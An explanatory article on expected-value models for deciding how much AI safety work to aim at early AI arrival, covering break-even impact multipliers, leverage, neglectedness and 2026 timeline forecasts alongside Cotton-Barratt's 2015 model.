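# Expected-value models of weighting AI safety work toward early AI arrival

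## What is being weighed when safety work is aimed at early AI?

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy that tries to stop advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe, above all by escaping human control. Nobody knows when systems powerful enough to do that will exist, but the date affects what the field should do today. Outreach to high-school students takes years to have an effect, while a detailed plan that uses only existing safety techniques is most useful if AI arrives within two or three years. Some people in the field argue that more effort should go into preparing for early arrival, even if it is unlikely, because an hour of work would make more difference if AI came soon.

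The case for aiming safety work at early AI is an expected-value argument, whether or not the people who make it write down any numbers. An action's expected value is the sum of its values in each possible circumstance, each multiplied by the probability of that circumstance. Here the circumstances are arrival dates. Early arrival may be improbable, which counts against preparing for it, and the dispute is over how much extra impact the work would need to have in that case to make up for the low probability.

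### Dates and thresholds

A timeline distribution is a person's probabilities for the date at which AI reaches a stated threshold. *Broad Timelines* (2026), by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, reproduces the distribution of Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the scenario *AI 2027* and is known for forecasting early arrival. Kokotajlo's threshold is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely single year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that AI reaches the threshold by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10% chance to a date more than 25 years away. Divided by US presidential term, the distribution puts 28% on the current term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that and 24% on later dates. Under this distribution, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

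Ord's median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Kokotajlo's 2030 is a forecast of a different event, so the eight-year gap between the two dates is not a disagreement about when one event will happen.

Other forecasters use different thresholds. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" is mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which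 AI research and development is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

People disagree about how far apart these events are. In a discussion of *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Ord had conflated AI able to take over, AI that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. On this view, a careful forecaster would need a separate probability distribution for each. Another reader answered that once half of humanity was unemployable and the rate of progress had doubled, AI systems would be doing AI research so fast that vastly superhuman AI would soon follow. Ord accepts that his threshold is vague but defends it because it is meant to mark the date by which safety work must have had its effect. With a more precise milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of remote workers, a planner would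 also have to forecast how long before or after it the real deadline falls.

The calculation therefore has to specify the threshold. A method for supervising automated researchers has to be ready before AI companies automate their research, while a defence against takeover can perhaps come a little later. Multiplying the probability of one event by the value of work that depends on another gives a meaningless result.

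A published distribution of AI arrival dates can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible and that no government steps in to slow it. A planner who thinks a slowdown is possible has to move some probability to later dates before using its figures.

### Probability times marginal impact

Write p(t) for the probability that AI reaches the threshold at date t. Write m(t) for the marginal impact of a project at that date: the improvement in the expected outcome from one more unit of work, given that AI arrives at t. The expected value of the unit of work is then

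V = Σ p(t) × m(t),

where the sign Σ means "add up over all arrival dates".

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two possible worlds. AI reaches the threshold by the end of 2030 in the early world, which has a 20% probability, and after 2030 in the late world, which has an 80% probability. A unit of work is one year of a researcher's time. Project A prepares for today's AI companies and methods, and Project B builds an institution that needs eight years to become useful. The middle columns give the assumed marginal impact of a unit of work on each project, in hundredths of a percentage point added to the chance that things go well.

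| | Arrival by end of 2030 (20%) | Arrival after 2030 (80%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 5 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 |
| Project B | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 |

Project A comes out ahead even though the world it prepares for is a quarter as likely as the other, but its lead is fragile. B would win if A's impact in the early world were 3 instead of 5, which would lower A's total to 1.0, or if the probability of arrival by 2030 were 10%.

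Ord makes this kind of calculation for a real decision, whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, so it would have roughly no impact if transformative AI arrives sooner and roughly its full impact otherwise. Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline, a smaller loss than Ord once supposed.

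Forethought's note calls the m(t) part of the formula "leverage". This is the marginal impact a given strategy would have if AI arrived on a given date, regardless of how likely that date is. Leverage depends on the strategy and the people carrying it out as much as on the date. In the table, A has high leverage and B has none if AI arrives by 2030.

The argument about leverage depends largely on neglectedness, which is how few resources a problem will receive in total before the world needs its solution. Early arrival leaves fewer years for anyone to contribute, so a problem with an early deadline tends to be more neglected. Returns diminish, so the tenth researcher-year spent on a problem usually adds more than the thousandth. But an early deadline can also make a problem less tractable, meaning that a given proportional increase in resources raises the chance of success by less. If a treaty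 takes eight years to negotiate, doubling the number of negotiators will not deliver it in two, even if there were few of them to begin with.

### Likely, dangerous, changeable

The formula has no separate term for how dangerous a world is. People who argue for early-arrival work often say that worlds where AI arrives early are more dangerous, and they may well be right. But the chance of catastrophe in a world is different from both the probability of that world and the amount by which one more unit of work would change that chance.

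In a 2020 discussion, Kokotajlo gave the extreme case, a danger over which people have no leverage. However dangerous a black hole heading for Earth would be, a planner may reasonably act as if there were none, because nothing anyone did would help. Kokotajlo then applied the same reasoning to whether there will be AI "warning shots", meaning accidents bad enough to alarm people but small enough to survive. Kokotajlo suggested that if the chance of success is 1% without warning shots and 10% with them, it is probably better to concentrate on the worlds that have them.

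The advice follows from those figures only with a further assumption, such as that a year of work raises the odds of success by a tenth of their current value. That year would then add 0.1 percentage points in the first world and a full point in the second. But leverage is how much work changes the chance of success, which the 1% and 10% figures don't measure. A world could have a 10% chance of success that depends entirely on luck, in which case more work would not raise it.

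If the risk of catastrophe is 2%, safety work can remove at most two percentage points of it. Forethought counts this limit among the reasons to expect fewer great opportunities for reducing risk if AI comes late. A higher risk leaves more room for reduction but doesn't guarantee that work will achieve it, and the same fact about risk can support opposite plans. *What timelines to act on*, a short 2026 essay by Delaney, sets out two such arguments. Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely overall may find that most of the risk comes from worlds where AI arrives unusually early, and work on those. Suppose, for illustration, that arrival by 2030 has a 20% chance and carries a 50% risk, while later arrival carries a 5% risk. Early arrival then contributes 10 percentage points of total risk and later arrival contributes 4. Someone who thinks catastrophe very likely may reason that the worlds humanity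 survives are mostly ones where AI arrives late, and work on those. Delaney calls this "playing to your outs", after card players who play as if the one card that could save them were coming.

Both arguments can be sound, because effort may do little in worlds where either failure or success is almost certain, and the most in worlds between those extremes. Which worlds fall in between depends on how dangerous one thinks AI is. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thinks riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, but adds that this depends on his views about the level of risk and which interventions are best.

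Giving a scenario more weight in one's plans also does not make it more probable. In the table above, arrival by 2030 supplies 1.0 of Project A's 1.4 units of value, or 71%, but its probability is still 20%, and a supporter of Project A should bet on it at 20%. Similarly, Delaney suggests acting on roughly the 30th percentile of one's timeline distribution, the date by which one gives AI a 30% chance of having arrived. This is advice about where to put effort and does not change the distribution.

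The two inputs respond to different evidence. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), Greenblatt almost doubled the probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from around 15% to a little under 30%, after seeing how well AI systems handled large software tasks. That evidence bears on p(t). Learning that three people were working on a safety problem, not three hundred, would change the estimate of m(t) but not the forecast of when AI will arrive.

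### Where the question came from

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that direct research on a distant danger is more valuable later, but that building up a field is more valuable early. Cotton-Barratt responded with an explicit model in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), and worried that early scenarios, though unlikely, might be getting too little attention given that nobody would have the chance to work on them later.

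In the November 2020 post *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo asked colleagues and readers what, apart from probability, should shift a person's plans toward short or long timelines. Kokotajlo's expected dates for AI's arrival had been moving closer.

The answers are nearly all claims about m(t), and they don't all agree. One held that AI safety would be most neglected if AI came either soon or very late, since a long lull in AI progress might discredit the field. Money would accumulate with time, which is a weak reason to favour late arrival. Knowledge would accumulate too, but present-day knowledge is a better fit for AI that arrives soon, and the writer thought these two effects roughly cancelled. Wars, pandemics or a collapse of public reasoning might remove the chance to influence anything before AI came, which works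 like a discount rate on worlds where AI arrives late.

Tractability was the most debated consideration. One answer in the 2020 discussion favoured working on early arrival because safety-minded people already worked at the companies likely to build the system. Its author gave OpenAI a 40% chance of building it and DeepMind 20%, conditional on arrival within seven years. A critic doubted that anyone could know which companies were likely to build it, because large technology and trading firms had the money and the motive to build very capable systems, and some had reason to keep quiet about them.

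Kokotajlo expected AI development to drift from the United States towards Asia, where Kokotajlo had fewer contacts, and so expected to have more influence if AI came early. A respondent objected that a person's influence need not follow their country's, just as their income need not follow its GDP. Kokotajlo replied that ideas travel through chains of acquaintances, and that the chains to important people in America were shorter. Another contributor, who expected to have little influence within four years, gave most weight to AI arriving in 4 to 25 years. Because they expected to have influence at different times, these people could have agreed on how likely each arrival date was and still been right to make different plans.

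Kokotajlo leaned towards giving early arrival a bit more weight than its probability alone would suggest, but nobody in the discussion gave a figure for the extra weight.

The dispute revived in 2026, after forecasts of AI's arrival had moved much closer. In January, Forethought argued that the case for focusing on early arrival leaves out the additional resources and better understanding that extra years would bring. In March, Ord warned that people already working on AI safety might be betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. Greenblatt replied that most of them should still focus on early AI. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, so his case rests on probability as well as leverage. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to stay useful if AI came late, more so than work aimed at late arrival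 would if AI came early. Delaney listed considerations on both sides and found those for focusing on early arrival "a bit stronger".

In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but rejects the advice to take up only projects that last a year or two. He argues that a five-year project might lose a fifth or even half of its expected value because AI could arrive before it finishes, but would still be the better choice if it could otherwise do ten times as much good as a shorter one.

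## How large must the impact multiplier be to outweigh a low probability?

Project A beat Project B partly because A still did a little good if AI arrived after 2030. Without that benefit, A would be worth 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 and B would be worth 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. B would win because the late world is four times as likely as the early one, while A's impact in the early world is only a little over three times B's impact in the late world.

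The same comparison works for any two projects that each help in only one world. Let p be the probability that AI reaches the threshold by the cut-off date. If early-world work has marginal impact m_E and late-world work has marginal impact m_L, their expected values are p × m_E and (1 − p) × m_L. These are equal when

m_E / m_L = (1 − p) / p.

The left side is the impact multiplier, the marginal impact of work in the early world divided by the marginal impact of work in the late world. The right side is the break-even multiplier, the value at which the two kinds of work have equal expected value. It equals the odds against early arrival.

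| Probability of early arrival | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 25% | 3 |
| 50% | 1 |

A given drop in the probability of early arrival raises the break-even multiplier much more when that probability is already low. In the August 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, Brendan Halstead judged the group's model too confident and lowered its 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. That change raises the break-even multiplier only from 0.4 to 0.7, whereas another 10-point drop, from 15% to 5%, would raise it from 5.7 to 19.

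Small errors in a low probability can therefore greatly change the required multiplier, and recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow. This doesn't prove that their current forecasts are also too slow, but a planner who used 5% when the right estimate was 10% would require a multiplier about twice as large as necessary.

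### Where to put the cut-off

A later cut-off makes the early world more probable, which lowers the break-even multiplier. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that AI matches top experts in the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. At that probability, work that helps only if AI arrives in that term needs 2.6 times the marginal impact of work that helps only if it arrives afterwards. In the same forecast, the probability by the end of the next term, in January 2033, is 63%, so moving the cut-off to that date lowers the break-even multiplier to 0.6.

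The impact multiplier also changes with the cut-off, because each world covers many arrival dates. Suppose AI has a 25% chance of arriving within two and a half years, a 25% chance of arriving in the next two and a half, and a 50% chance of arriving later. Suppose also that a unit of well-aimed work has a marginal impact of 4 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

With the cut-off at two and a half years, the early world's impact is 4 and the late world's average is (25 × 2 + 50 × 1) / 75 = 1.33. The impact multiplier is therefore 3, which is the break-even value for a 25% probability, so early-world and late-world work have equal expected value. With the cut-off at five years, the early world's average is 3 and the late world's is 1. The impact multiplier is still 3, but the probability is now 50% and the break-even value is 1, so early-world work has a much higher expected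 value.

These two results are consistent because they compare different kinds of work. The cut-off should depend on the projects being compared. For a safety plan built around today's AI models, it is roughly when those models will be obsolete, while for an institution that takes eight years to become useful, it is eight years away.

### What the forecasts of 2026 require

Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, which gives a break-even multiplier of 4. Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research at 25% within two and a half years, which gives a multiplier of 3, and at 50% within five years, which gives a multiplier of 1.

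Writing for Redwood Research in April, Greenblatt gave fuller figures for two versions of the threshold, both forecast for the end of 2028. He gave a 26% chance to full automation, the point at which firing all the humans would slow AI research by only about 5%. He gave a 30% chance to "AI R&D parity", the point at which a company would do better to fire all its human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. These probabilities imply break-even multipliers of 2.8 and 2.3. His earlier forecast of 15% for full automation would have required a multiplier of 5.7, so the update halved the multiplier needed to justify work aimed at early AI arrival.

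He also warned that these estimates were unstable, and he had changed them moderately over the previous week. Raising or lowering the 26% estimate by five percentage points would change the break-even multiplier to 2.2 or 3.8, respectively.

The break-even multiplier is 1 when the cut-off is a forecaster's median arrival date. Greenblatt's median for AI R&D parity was early 2031. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, had a median of early 2030 for a comparable milestone. Greenblatt's median for parity in the whole industrial base behind AI, and in warfare, was late 2034. On his medians, the multiplier for work that has to be ready for that later event therefore falls to 1 at a cut-off more than three years later than for AI R&D parity.

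Subtracting medians is a poor way to convert a forecast from one threshold to another. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and for AI that outperforms top experts are about three and a half years apart, but he estimates that the second would typically follow the first by about 1.75 years if the first comes before 2035. Each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances compound, pushing the later milestone's median further out.

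All of these figures predate METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds because progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, and researchers also need computing power to test their methods. To double overall progress, AI may have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation of AI research is both closer than he had thought and approaching faster.

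In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the new evidence to update their forecasts. All six authors, including Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028.

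| Forecast | Threshold | Cut-off | Probability | Break-even multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, March 2026 | AI able to take over the world | Within five years | About 20% | 4 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Within 2.5 years | 25% | 3 |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Within five years | 50% | 1 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 | 26% | 2.8 |
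| Greenblatt, April 2026 | AI R&D parity | End of 2028 | 30% | 2.3 |
| Kokotajlo, as reproduced by Ord, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts | January 2029 | 28% | 2.6 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts | End of 2027 | 35–65% | 1.9 to 0.5 |

The last two rows use nearly the same threshold. Even the most cautious November author now gives a higher probability for the end of 2027 than Kokotajlo previously gave for a date one year later.

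The November figures warrant caution. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and say their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the main conclusions. Their methods give central dates for the superhuman AI researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. That spread matters much more to a planner whose cut-off is the end of 2027 than to one whose cut-off is the end of 2028.

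These forecasts, like the group's earlier ones, assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose a planner accepts a 50% chance of arrival before 2028 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent arrival before then. The overall probability is then 35%, and the break-even multiplier rises from 1 to 1.9.

If early arrival is more than 50% likely, a planner can favour early-world work without believing that it has a higher marginal impact than late-world work. At a 65% chance of early arrival, work that helps only in the late world must have 1.9 times the marginal impact of early-world work to tie with it.

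### Dating decisions instead of capabilities

The method extends to any number of periods. A planner multiplies each period's probability by its leverage, then rescales the products to sum to 100%. The result is a leverage-weighted distribution, which gives each period's share of total expected impact.

In *Timelines to what?*, a post for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, Trevor Levin (tlevin, 2026) made this calculation for four periods, starting from when decisions are made rather than when AI reaches some level of capability. The decisions that matter most for how AI turns out will probably fall on both sides of any capability milestone, although people tend to treat the milestone as a deadline after which their work no longer counts. Some of these decisions have probably already been made. Others will come around the time AI first threatens human survival, and if humanity gets through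 that, it will still have to decide what to do with AI's abilities.

In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed a rough split of "decision importance" that puts 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. This split falls much later than his forecasts of capabilities. His 26% chance of full automation by the end of 2028 gives a break-even multiplier of 2.8 for work before 2029, while the 15% share of decision importance gives 5.7, about twice as high.

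Levin then assumed that, compared with 2029–2036, leverage is three times as high before 2029 and a third as high after 2036. The figures are adapted from an internal survey, and Levin says they may be totally wrong.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage | Product | Leverage-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
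| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The two-world formula gives the same result as this table. Average leverage after 2028 is 58.3 / 85 = 0.69, so the impact multiplier for the years before 2029 is 3 / 0.69 = 4.4. That is less than the required 5.7, so the first period has a little under half the total.

The starting distribution matters as much as the multipliers. Kokotajlo's distribution assigns 28%, 35%, 13% and 24% of the probability to presidential terms that almost exactly match Levin's four periods. Weighting these by Levin's leverage figures gives 60%, 25%, 9% and 6%. Kokotajlo's distribution differs from the one Levin uses partly because they reflect different forecasters' views, and partly because one dates capabilities and the other dates decisions.

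The multiplier of 3 rests on Levin's arguments for high leverage in worlds where AI arrives early, but the calculation applies it to decisions made early, which may matter most in worlds where AI arrives late. For example, a law passed in 2028 could have its main effect in 2034. Few people may be working on AI safety in 2028 regardless of when AI arrives, so the argument that the work is neglected still largely applies. The argument that today's planners know which companies and techniques will matter applies less well, because both may have changed by 2034. A multiplier below 3 would therefore be reasonable for some of these early decisions.

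### A master's degree or a job

The example in *Timelines to what?* shows how much lower the multiplier could be without changing the advice. Someone is choosing between an entry-level policy job and a master's degree in public policy that would run from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree would make them 40% more effective each year from 2029 through 2036. Their impact otherwise stays constant.

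With a single arrival date, the end of 2033, the job and the degree tie, because seven years of work at normal effectiveness equals five years at 1.4 times normal. When Levin used a distribution of arrival dates instead, the degree barely won. Weighting by decision importance favours the degree more. If work counts only in the period when it is done, the job is worth 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 points through 2036, while the degree is worth 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. Work after 2036 is worth the same either way, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

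With leverage of 3 before 2029, the job's total rises to 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree's stays at 63. Levin concludes that it is better to "show up to the fire immediately with a less powerful hose".

A much smaller multiplier would have been enough to favor the job. By taking the degree, the student gives up 15 points of decision importance in 2027–28 and gains 40% of the 45 points in the next two periods, which is 18. The job is therefore better if leverage in the first period is more than 18 / 15 = 1.2 times the leverage in the next two. The two-world formula requires a much higher multiplier, 5.7, because it applies to trading all early impact for all late impact, whereas the student would have most of the later impact without the degree. At Levin's multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double the student's yearly impact for the choices to tie.

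The figure of 1.2 is based on the assumptions that all 15 points belong to decisions made in 2027–28 and that a new recruit can influence those decisions from the first day. Both assumptions favour the job. If five of the points belong to decisions made before 2027, or made before the recruit has any influence, the break-even multiplier is 18 / 10 = 1.8. It reaches 3 only when six points are left. The calculation also assumes that early work has no value later, which favours the degree. If contacts made in 2027 still help in 2031, the break-even multiplier is below 1.2.

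Levin doesn't conclude that nobody should take a master's degree, and suspects that the field's current division of effort is not especially far from the leverage-weighted shares. But the example is close enough that a modest change in forecasts can change the result. If evidence like METR's led someone to move three points of decision importance from after 2036 to 2027–28, the job would tie with the degree even with equal leverage in every period.

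## How did the first explicit model compare early and late AI?

Levin's leverage figure of 3 was a single guess at the whole multiplier. Cotton-Barratt's 2015 report builds the multiplier from quantities that people can estimate separately, mainly the total resources safety work will receive by each deadline and how useful present-day work will be by then.

In a note at the end of the 2014 essay that prompted the report, Ord credited Cotton-Barratt with the point that a danger that comes early will be more neglected, especially if the field is growing. Ord considered this a major reason to still do some direct research early.

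### What counted as "soon"

Cotton-Barratt compared two problems. The AI-soon problem, S, is to make AI safe if roughly human-level general AI first arrives within 20 years of 2015 (by 2035). The AI-later problem, L, is the same task if such AI first arrives between 2035 and 2085.

Cotton-Barratt put the boundary at 20 years because he thought the best strategies would diverge around there, and he invited readers to move it. If AI was 50 years away, it might make sense to encourage people into AI safety careers, which could take decades to produce results. If it was less than 20 years away, he favoured direct research, perhaps based on guesses about what kind of AI would arrive, so that the field would have at least some cases solved. When a reader asked what this research would involve, he suggested studying the designs most likely to produce AI, finding ways to contain it, and collecting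 good data on human values in case machines could learn values easily. He thought all of this might be useless but could still be worth trying.

Almost everyone at the time considered "later" much more likely than "soon". Ord cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

Most of the arrival dates disputed today count as "soon" by the report's definition, including Kokotajlo's median of 2030 and Greenblatt's of early 2031. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead estimated an 80% chance of an automated coder by January 2035. Ord notes in *Broad Timelines* that before ChatGPT, "short timelines" meant something like 10 to 20 years.

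Some forecasts still fall in "later", including Ord's median of 2038 and Erdil's of 2045. The furthest date, 2050, comes from LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports this as the panel's median for AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

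### Why an extra unit of work is worth 1/x

The model depends on a claim about diminishing returns that Cotton-Barratt had worked out a year earlier in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). The difficulty of some problems is predictable. For example, a planner could estimate the high cost of giving every child a laptop. But in 2014 nobody knew, even to within a factor of ten, how much work it would take to build an economical fusion reactor or write down a concrete description of human values.

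Cotton-Barratt assumes such a problem has a fixed difficulty D, the amount of resources needed to solve it. Spending less than D achieves nothing. The planner doesn't know D and assigns probabilities to its possible values.

A planner who is unsure even of D's order of magnitude can reasonably spread probability along a logarithmic scale, where the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. The result should be a wide, smooth curve. Cotton-Barratt approximates it with a uniform distribution on that scale, so D is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between a lowest plausible value a and a highest plausible value b.

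Let x be the total resources that everyone together puts into the problem. They succeed if D is no larger than x, and the probability of that is the share of the box lying below x:

P(success) = ln(x/a) / ln(b/a).

The denominator is fixed, so the chance of success rises with the logarithm of x. These are logarithmic returns, under which each doubling of total resources adds the same amount to the chance of success. One more unit of resources adds the slope of this curve,

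1 / (x × ln(b/a)),

which is proportional to 1/x.

Suppose a problem takes D researcher-years to solve, where D is between 10 and 100,000 and has a 25% chance of falling in each of the four orders of magnitude in that range. A field that puts in 100 researcher-years has a 25% chance of success, one that puts in 1,000 has a 50% chance, and each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. One extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 points if the total would otherwise be 100, but only 0.011 points if it would be 1,000. The extra year changes the outcome only if D falls between the old total and the new one, and on a logarithmic scale the gap from 100 to 101 is about ten times as wide as the gap from 1,000 to 1,001.

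The argument applies only when the planner is very uncertain. Cotton-Barratt's rough test is that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. He concedes that the flat box is never exactly right, and in his illustration it differs from the smoother curve by up to about a factor of two over the central range. But the 1/x rule doesn't depend entirely on the box. Cotton-Barratt also considered a planner who doesn't know the problem's scale, only that people have spent x on it without success. For that planner, the chance that the next unit solves the problem is α/x, where α is a constant reflecting how hard such problems tend to be.

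AI safety may be a field of many problems, not just one. Cotton-Barratt argued that such a field should also have roughly logarithmic returns if its problems' difficulties span several orders of magnitude and harder problems are not systematically more valuable. Each order of magnitude of difficulty then contains a similar number of problems, so solving them yields about the same benefit as solving those in the previous one but takes ten times the resources.

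He tested this on a toy model of a field with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last, and workers spread evenly across the unsolved ones. After 1,000 units of work, an extra unit did about a quarter as much good as it had after 200 units, compared with a fifth under strictly logarithmic returns. The match was worse near the end of the field, where going from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the value of an extra unit by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the factor of 2 that logarithmic returns would give.

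A planner who knows more about a problem should depart from the 1/x rule. In the comments on Kwa's *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022), one reader called logarithmic returns "essentially an ignorance prior" and gave COVID vaccines as a counterexample. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million would barely have changed the chance of success, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have changed the chance a lot. If AI safety also has a large minimum cost, and an early deadline leaves the field well short of it, then the rule overstates the value of work aimed at early AI arrival.

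### The three factors

For a problem with a deadline, x is the total effort people will have put in by the time the world needs the solution, including future work. finm (2024) works through this case in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, starting from the effort others will make anyway and asking how much one person's addition raises the chance of success. Cotton-Barratt commented that extra work on an all-or-nothing problem often only makes the solution come sooner. He thought the main exceptions were problems that must be solved by a particular time, which is how his 2015 report treats AI safety.

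Let r(S) be the total resources that AI safety will have received if AI arrives by 2035, and r(L) the total if it arrives between 2035 and 2085. One more unit of fully relevant work raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/r(S) in the first case and 1/r(L) in the second.

Work done long before AI arrives is usually only partly relevant, so the model multiplies each of these amounts by a relevance factor, n(S) or n(L). This factor is how useful a unit of work done today is for the problem as it will be when AI arrives, compared with a unit done when AI is close. The totals r(S) and r(L) use the same weighting, so a badly aimed researcher-year from 2015 counts for less than a well-aimed one from 2034.

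The relevance factor comes from an effect that Ord's 2014 essay calls nearsightedness. Ord imagined a researcher who spends a decade working to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. She made no mistake given what she knew, but she would have achieved more by doing the work later. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. If AI comes sooner, the problem has less time to change, so n(S) should usually be larger than n(L).

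The expected value of one more unit of work is the probability of facing the problem, times the relevance factor, divided by total resources. Dividing the value for S by the value for L gives Cotton-Barratt's ratio:

v(S) / v(L) = [p(S) / p(L)] × [n(S) / n(L)] × [r(L) / r(S)].

The later problem's resources are the numerator of the last factor because an extra unit of work adds less to a problem the more work others will do on it.

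An appendix to the report includes a fourth factor, ln(b/a) in the derivation, for how widely the difficulty of each problem might range. Cotton-Barratt dropped it from the main model because it is unlikely to be large. Even if one problem's difficulty ranged over six orders of magnitude and the other's over only three, the factor would be just 2.

Kwa makes a similar point with an example in which doubling the resources for a problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. Under logarithmic returns, a problem one-tenth as tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most solvable problems are easier than that.

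### What the estimates gave

Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of the three ratios from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that published the report. He got eight estimates of the probability ratio, made after a group discussion, and five estimates of each of the other two ratios, made without discussion.

| Factor | Meaning | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
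| p(S) / p(L) | Probability of arrival by 2035, relative to arrival in 2035–2085 | 8 | 0.22 |
| n(S) / n(L) | Relevance of today's work if AI arrives by 2035, relative to 2035–2085 | 5 | 1.5 |
| r(L) / r(S) | Total resources if AI arrives in 2035–2085, relative to arrival by 2035 | 5 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3,

so an extra unit of work aimed at arrival by 2035 had about three times the direct value of a unit aimed at later arrival.

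The break-even calculation gives the same result. A probability ratio of 0.22 means that, if AI arrives before 2085, it has about an 18% chance of arriving by 2035. The break-even multiplier is 1/0.22, or about 4.5. The other two factors give an impact multiplier of 1.5 × 10 = 15, more than three times the break-even value. At that multiplier, early-world work would break even at a probability of only one in sixteen, or about 6%.

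Most of that 15 comes from neglectedness. If today's work were equally relevant in both worlds, the multiplier would be 10, still more than twice the break-even value. The relevance advantage of 1.5 alone would be far below break-even.

A tenfold difference in resources doesn't require much growth in the field. If AI arrived at the midpoint of the early or late period, it would come 10 or 45 years after 2015. With the same resources every year, the field's total by the later date would be 4.5 times its total by the earlier one. With 4% annual growth, it would be about ten times as large. This rough check ignores work done before 2015 and treats every year's work as equally relevant. Cotton-Barratt expected the world to be wealthier by the later period and thought it might also give the problem more attention.

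Uncertainty about future resources makes the last factor harder to estimate. Marginal impact is proportional to 1/r, so a planner should average 1/r over the possibilities, rather than r. Suppose the field will have put in 200 researcher-years if AI comes by 2035, and either 1,000 or 100,000, with equal probability, if AI comes later. The average late total is 50,500, about 250 times the early one. But if AI comes late, an extra unit of work does nearly all its expected good in the case where the field stays small. Averaging 1/r, as Cotton-Barratt recommends, therefore gives a factor of about 10.

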